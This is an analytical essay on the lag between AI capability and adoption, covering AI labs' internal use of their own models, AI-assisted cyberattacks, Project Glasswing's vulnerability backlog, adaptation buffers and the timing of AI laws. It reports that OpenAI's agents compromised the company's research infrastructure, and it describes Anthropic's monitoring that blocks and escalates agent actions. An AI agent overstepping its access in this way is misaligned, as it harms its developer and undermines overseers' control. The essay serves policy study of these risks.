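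Bick and colleagues' figures for medical and compliance work are consistent with both organizational barriers and technical limits. Among workers who prescribe medical treatments or devices, 5% use AI for that task, compared with a prediction of about 26%. Among those who check documents for accuracy or compliance, 8% use it, compared with a prediction of 28%. Privacy rules and liability could keep use low however capable the models are, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but use may also be low because the models still make too many mistakes.

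The two sides differ about how AI will become reliable enough for such work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect each field to need its own slow testing in real conditions, as driving did. Amodei expects training on a wide range of tasks to carry over to new ones, as training on internet text did for language. His OSWorld figures show that general training can quickly raise scores on a simulated desktop. Nobody has yet shown the same for prescribing. A fair test there would compare use before and after a clear gain in reliability, with privacy and liability rules unchanged.

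## What does the gap mean for when AI is deployed where safety is at stake?

If capability arrives earlier than people expect and adoption comes later, the gap between them will be longer than planned. That matters most where AI failure or misuse could cause serious harm, or where people use AI to prevent such harm. A long gap can help by leaving time for testing. But AI companies and attackers use new abilities within months, while the organizations that most need protection are often slow to change.

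### How two small errors add up

Suppose planners expect AI to be able to do some job by 2028 and expect wide use for that job by 2030. They have planned for a gap of two years. If the ability arrives in 2027 and wide use in 2031, each forecast was wrong by only one year, but the gap is four years:

extra years in the gap = years capability came early + years adoption came late = 1 + 1 = 2.

If adoption comes early, the second term is negative and the errors cancel.

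| Case | Capability | Wide use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 2028 | 2030 | 2 years |
| Capability early, adoption late | 2027 | 2031 | 4 years |
| Capability early, adoption on time | 2027 | 2030 | 3 years |
| Both early | 2027 | 2029 | 2 years |

Since 2025, US firms have adopted AI roughly on schedule, which fits the third row, and AI companies' revenue fits the fourth. This makes the four-year gap the less likely outcome for ordinary office use. But in every row where capability arrives early, planners have a year less to prepare.

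### AI companies use their own models first

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, before or without public release. It avoids most of the steps that delay other organizations. The company has no supplier to negotiate with, its staff already know the model, and much of the output is code, which a computer can check.

Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and more than 90% in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Research involves more than code, so Anthropic also estimates how much of the whole process AI has taken over. Claude led 26% of the work in August, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), up from under 1% in February, according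 to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had taken it over, so the company's model was rating its own role. More than 90% of the work was rated at least "collaboration", which is one step below "leading", so about two thirds of the work was at the collaboration level. A slightly different interpretation of "leading" could change the 26% substantially.

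OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's agents were running for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labor in its research organization, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest bills at $23,000 a day by November. Across the US economy, by contrast, workers used generative AI in about 5% of their work hours in August 2026.

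Success rates are more informative than running time, because an agent can run for a long time and achieve little. In October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code that runs finished models for users.

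Outsiders doubt some of the conclusions companies draw from such figures. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey behind that conclusion was small and its questions were coarse, and the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

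Anthropic and Redwood Research also disagree about how much higher staff productivity would speed up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it observed. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes that to mean about a 40-fold gain and guesses that fivefold would be enough. The 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's October assessment fits Redwood's guess more easily.

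Internal deployment can cause harm before a model is public. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used to train models, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7 it further restricted work on its Astra models after preliminary evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities.

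The August restriction hardly slowed OpenAI's research as a whole. In the following week, researchers used 59.2% less computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra models but 17.2% more on other models, which made up about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra had accounted for about a quarter of this computing power and that the total fell by only about 2%. Restricting one model may therefore do little to delay the next one.

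People can check only a tiny part of what agents do inside these companies. Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August, and a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of them, according to IT之家. A second system flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks and passes roughly the 50 most urgent to people. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk staff.

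### Attackers and downloadable models

Attackers can also adopt AI quickly, partly because failed attempts do them little harm. A hospital would reject a diagnostic tool that failed 99% of the time, but an attacker who used an agent with a 1% success rate against 10,000 companies would break into about 100 of them.

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

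Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor how people use it or switch it off. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading Chinese models were about four months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It suspected that the true gap was longer, because it saw no Chinese model equal to Claude Mythos Preview, as a four-month gap would have implied. Either way, attackers get a new ability much sooner than most firms start using it.

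### Hospitals, infrastructure and government

Hospitals, power companies and government agencies adopt technology slowly, partly for good reasons. The delay lets doctors compare a tool's advice with their own judgment and lets regulators see early failures elsewhere. But the delay helps only if someone outside the company that makes the tool tests it, as the case of Epic's sepsis tool shows.

Slow adoption can also end abruptly. Take again a 60-minute task and a 15-minute check that misses one mistake in five, at a cost of 100 hours for each missed mistake. If AI gets the task wrong with probability e, the expected time with AI is

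15 + e × (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 6,000) = 15 + 1,248e minutes.

Using AI takes less than 60 minutes when the error rate, e, is below 3.6%. If the error rate halves every year, it might be 7% one year, when using AI takes 102 minutes, and 3.5% the next, when it takes 59. Every hospital with similar costs would then have a reason to switch at about the same time. Regulators who had watched several years of low use could have only months to prepare.

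The same arithmetic suggests that different tasks would switch in different years. If a missed mistake cost 1,000 hours instead of 100, the error rate would have to fall below 0.4%, which would take more than three further years of halving. Budgets, contracts and training would also spread out the change. Hospitals took years to adopt electronic records, even with federal payments.

### Adaptation buffers

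In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when the best models gain a dangerous ability and when widely available models have it. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defenses.

Her argument rests on cost. Training the very best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. She writes that a task may need a world-class computing cluster at first and run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments can therefore track the few companies at the frontier, but they would struggle to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from everyone indefinitely.

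She compares this with nuclear weapons in a world where bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by guarding enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent ban on spreading dangerous AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective every year. Instead, she suggests using the buffer for measures such as training infrastructure operators, building the newest models into defensive software, and stockpiling protective equipment for pandemics, though she says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

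In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe the aim of adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. They recommend adaptation alongside efforts to influence which systems companies build and how widely those systems spread, because such efforts become less practical as more developers become able to build advanced AI.

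A simple calculation shows when a buffer is long enough. Let c be the date when a company first reaches a dangerous capability and l the time until attackers can get it. Let s be the date when defenders start preparing and b the time they need. Then

exposure = (s + b) − (c + l).

If defenders start when the capability appears, s equals c and the exposure is b − l. In the table, the buffer is six months, defenses take two years to build, and defenders plan to start a year before the forecast date.

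| | Capability appears | Attackers get it | Defenders start | Defenses ready | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | January 2028 | July 2028 | January 2027 | January 2029 | 6 months |
| Capability a year early | January 2027 | July 2027 | January 2027 | January 2029 | 18 months |

Forecasting the capability a year too late adds a full year of exposure, however accurate the adoption forecast was.

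Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the spread of new models, which increases l, and researchers can improve forecasts of specific dangerous abilities so defenders can start earlier. She warns that the buffer may still be too short, especially if several threats arrive together or if a new technique suddenly makes widely available models better at hacking. She also excludes the risk that AI systems escape human control, where she is much less hopeful that society could adapt.

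### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Project Glasswing is the clearest test of an adaptation buffer so far. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to find and fix flaws in important software. The partners it named were mostly large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). They included no hospitals, power companies or government agencies, though many of these depend on the partners' software. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

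Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Repairing flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, was much slower than finding them. Anthropic reports the flaws to each project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's count for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for November.

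| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

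The real backlog is smaller than 4,458. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, and some will be false alarms. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic also lowered some of its totals in November because many of its reports were duplicates. But many flaws have not reached maintainers. Claude models had flagged 37,966 candidates by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, confirming 94%. Anthropic says this human review is the bottleneck.

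VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a less favorable count of only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the difference to the status labels in Anthropic's records, where 217 findings are marked "fixed" while 629 have a published patch. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the comparison.

Cornelißen agrees with VulnCheck about the load on maintainers. In one analysis, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws as critical or high, but maintainers put 51.3% in those categories. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had made public 34 reports from a later batch, and its developers judged that 19 of them described no vulnerability. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report less serious flaws in public because it receives so many reports.

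In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier (2026) doubts that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic has not released the details. If he is right, the buffer was shorter than it seemed, because attackers could already have used other models. But there is some evidence against his view. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version.

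Organizations that own their code fix flaws in it far faster than open-source maintainers do. Customers using Claude Security, an Anthropic tool for checking one's own software, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the customers could also assign paid staff to fix them. Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. They were short of people to check reports and write fixes, so a model that was better at finding flaws would only have lengthened the queue.

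A published patch protects users only after they install it, and Anthropic doesn't know how many have. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes an article in which Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves users less time to update.

The known damage is small so far. VulnCheck found 442 public records of vulnerabilities that credit Anthropic, and attackers are known to have exploited two of them. But the records cover only public flaws, so they leave out the partners' private repairs, which may be the project's largest benefit.

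### Laws with fixed dates

Three US states have passed laws on the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and reports of serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

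Illinois enacted the law in July 2026, and the audits will begin about 17 months later. If METR's time horizon kept doubling about every 3.6 months, as it has recently, it would grow about 30-fold in that time. At METR's slowest estimate, a doubling every 196 days, it would grow almost sevenfold. The AI Futures Project's forecasters thought in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, before any Illinois audit.

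Legislators need to give companies notice and may have to create a new kind of auditor, so a delay is hard to avoid. But setting a fixed date means forecasting how much will change before then, and such forecasts have moved quickly. Between the turn of the year and the spring of 2026, Eli Lifland's median date for the automation of programming moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project. That shift is about as long as the whole delay before the Illinois audits.

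New York's revenue threshold has a different weakness. It could exclude a company that kept a powerful model for its own research and sold little. The threshold does cover Anthropic and OpenAI, whose internal deployment is the best documented.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible". It assumes, for example, that no government intervenes to slow development. The forecasters had not been clear about this before, and some had assumed no slowdown while their published notes implied the opposite. They decided that a forecast with this condition is more informative than one that also includes guesses about how likely each kind of slowdown is.

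Another good reason for the condition is that legislators who relied on a forecast that already assumed they would act might conclude they did not need to, and the forecast would then be wrong.

A slowdown is a real possibility. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Anthropic's chief executive has called for coordination to pace the frontier. Policymakers who want to know what will probably happen must therefore add their own estimate. Suppose that the conditional forecast gives a 50% chance of some capability by the end of 2028. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would cut this to 20%, the overall chance is

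0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%.

The 41% is the better figure for predicting effects on jobs or tax revenue. People preparing defenses should plan with the 50%, because defenses have to be ready if nobody slows down. Policymakers also need to add delays the forecast omits, such as the time before a company releases the model, before attackers can copy it, and before a hospital or water company can protect itself. The forecast gives only c in the exposure formula, and the other three terms have to come from people who know the sector.

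### Is the gap mainly a benefit?

A long gap between AI capability and adoption could be welcome. If institutions set the pace of diffusion, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, society will have years to find problems and adjust, and there is little reason for drastic measures. Such measures are also burdensome. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* cites nuclear nonproliferation, which has required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments could at least partly enforce nonproliferation because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no bottleneck that is as easy to control.

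The objection is strong for harms that depend on ordinary adoption. AI can't give bad advice to patients at a hospital that doesn't use it, and each year of delay leaves time to test better systems. The evidence on attacks also supports part of the objection, since the UK agency thought familiar precautions would have stopped nearly all of them.

Slow adoption gives less protection against harms that don't depend on ordinary adoption. OpenAI's agents compromised its systems without any customer being involved, and attackers did not wait for firms to reorganize. Slow adoption makes such harms worse if it also delays defenses, as the backlog of unpatched software suggests it does. A long gap may also hide the problem. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) observes that most of the world still thinks of AI as chatbots and better search. Voters who know only those uses may see little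 reason to pay for protection.

### Rules triggered by capability and rules triggered by deployment

A rule should take effect by the time the harm it prevents becomes possible. The table applies this to four kinds of harm.

| Harm | Becomes possible when | Trigger | Suitable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model damages its developer's systems, or thieves steal it | The developer first runs it | Capability | Security standards, monitoring of agents, incident reports, access for outside evaluators |
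| Attackers use a new ability against others | Attackers get a model that has it, perhaps months after the frontier | Capability | Help with patching, warnings to infrastructure operators, controlled early access for defenders |
| A hospital's AI gives wrong advice | The hospital starts using it | Deployment | Trials on the hospital's own patients, human approval, clear liability |
| Many hospitals rely on one model and it fails | Use is deep and widespread | Deployment | Backup procedures, limits on reliance on one supplier |

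Unlike a rule with a fixed start date, a rule triggered by AI capability takes effect earlier if progress is faster than expected. It also covers internal deployment, which a rule tied to public release would miss. Its weakness is that it depends on tests that may not measure capability accurately. METR marks time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable, and OpenAI restricted Astra on evidence it called preliminary. Some models also do much better on benchmarks than at real work, so a test could trigger the rule years before it is needed.

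The harm from a false alarm depends on the rule it triggers. The August restriction on Astra reduced the computing power OpenAI was using for reinforcement learning by about 2%, so OpenAI lost little even if the preliminary evidence was wrong. A ban on publishing models would be far more burdensome and should require stronger evidence.

Rules that take effect when AI is deployed need a reliable record of who uses it. Some firms don't know whether they use AI, which can come inside other software, so a hospital might not realize that a rule applied to it. Requiring the seller to declare the AI and register each hospital that uses it would be more reliable than asking hospitals.

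Some defenses take longer to build than the buffer lasts, so even a capability trigger would be too late. In the example with a six-month buffer and two years of work, defenders have to begin 18 months before the capability exists, so they have to rely on a forecast. If they timed the work to the forecasters' median date, they would start late about half the time, and more often if forecasts keep underestimating capability gains. Defenders could instead begin once forecasters see a 10% or 20% chance that the capability will arrive within 18 months. They would sometimes prepare too early, but better patching and stockpiles of protective equipment are useful anyway.

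Developers need to test a model's capabilities before publishing its weights, whatever use they have in mind. After release, a regulator can tell a hospital to stop using the model, but nobody can take back the copies that attackers have downloaded.
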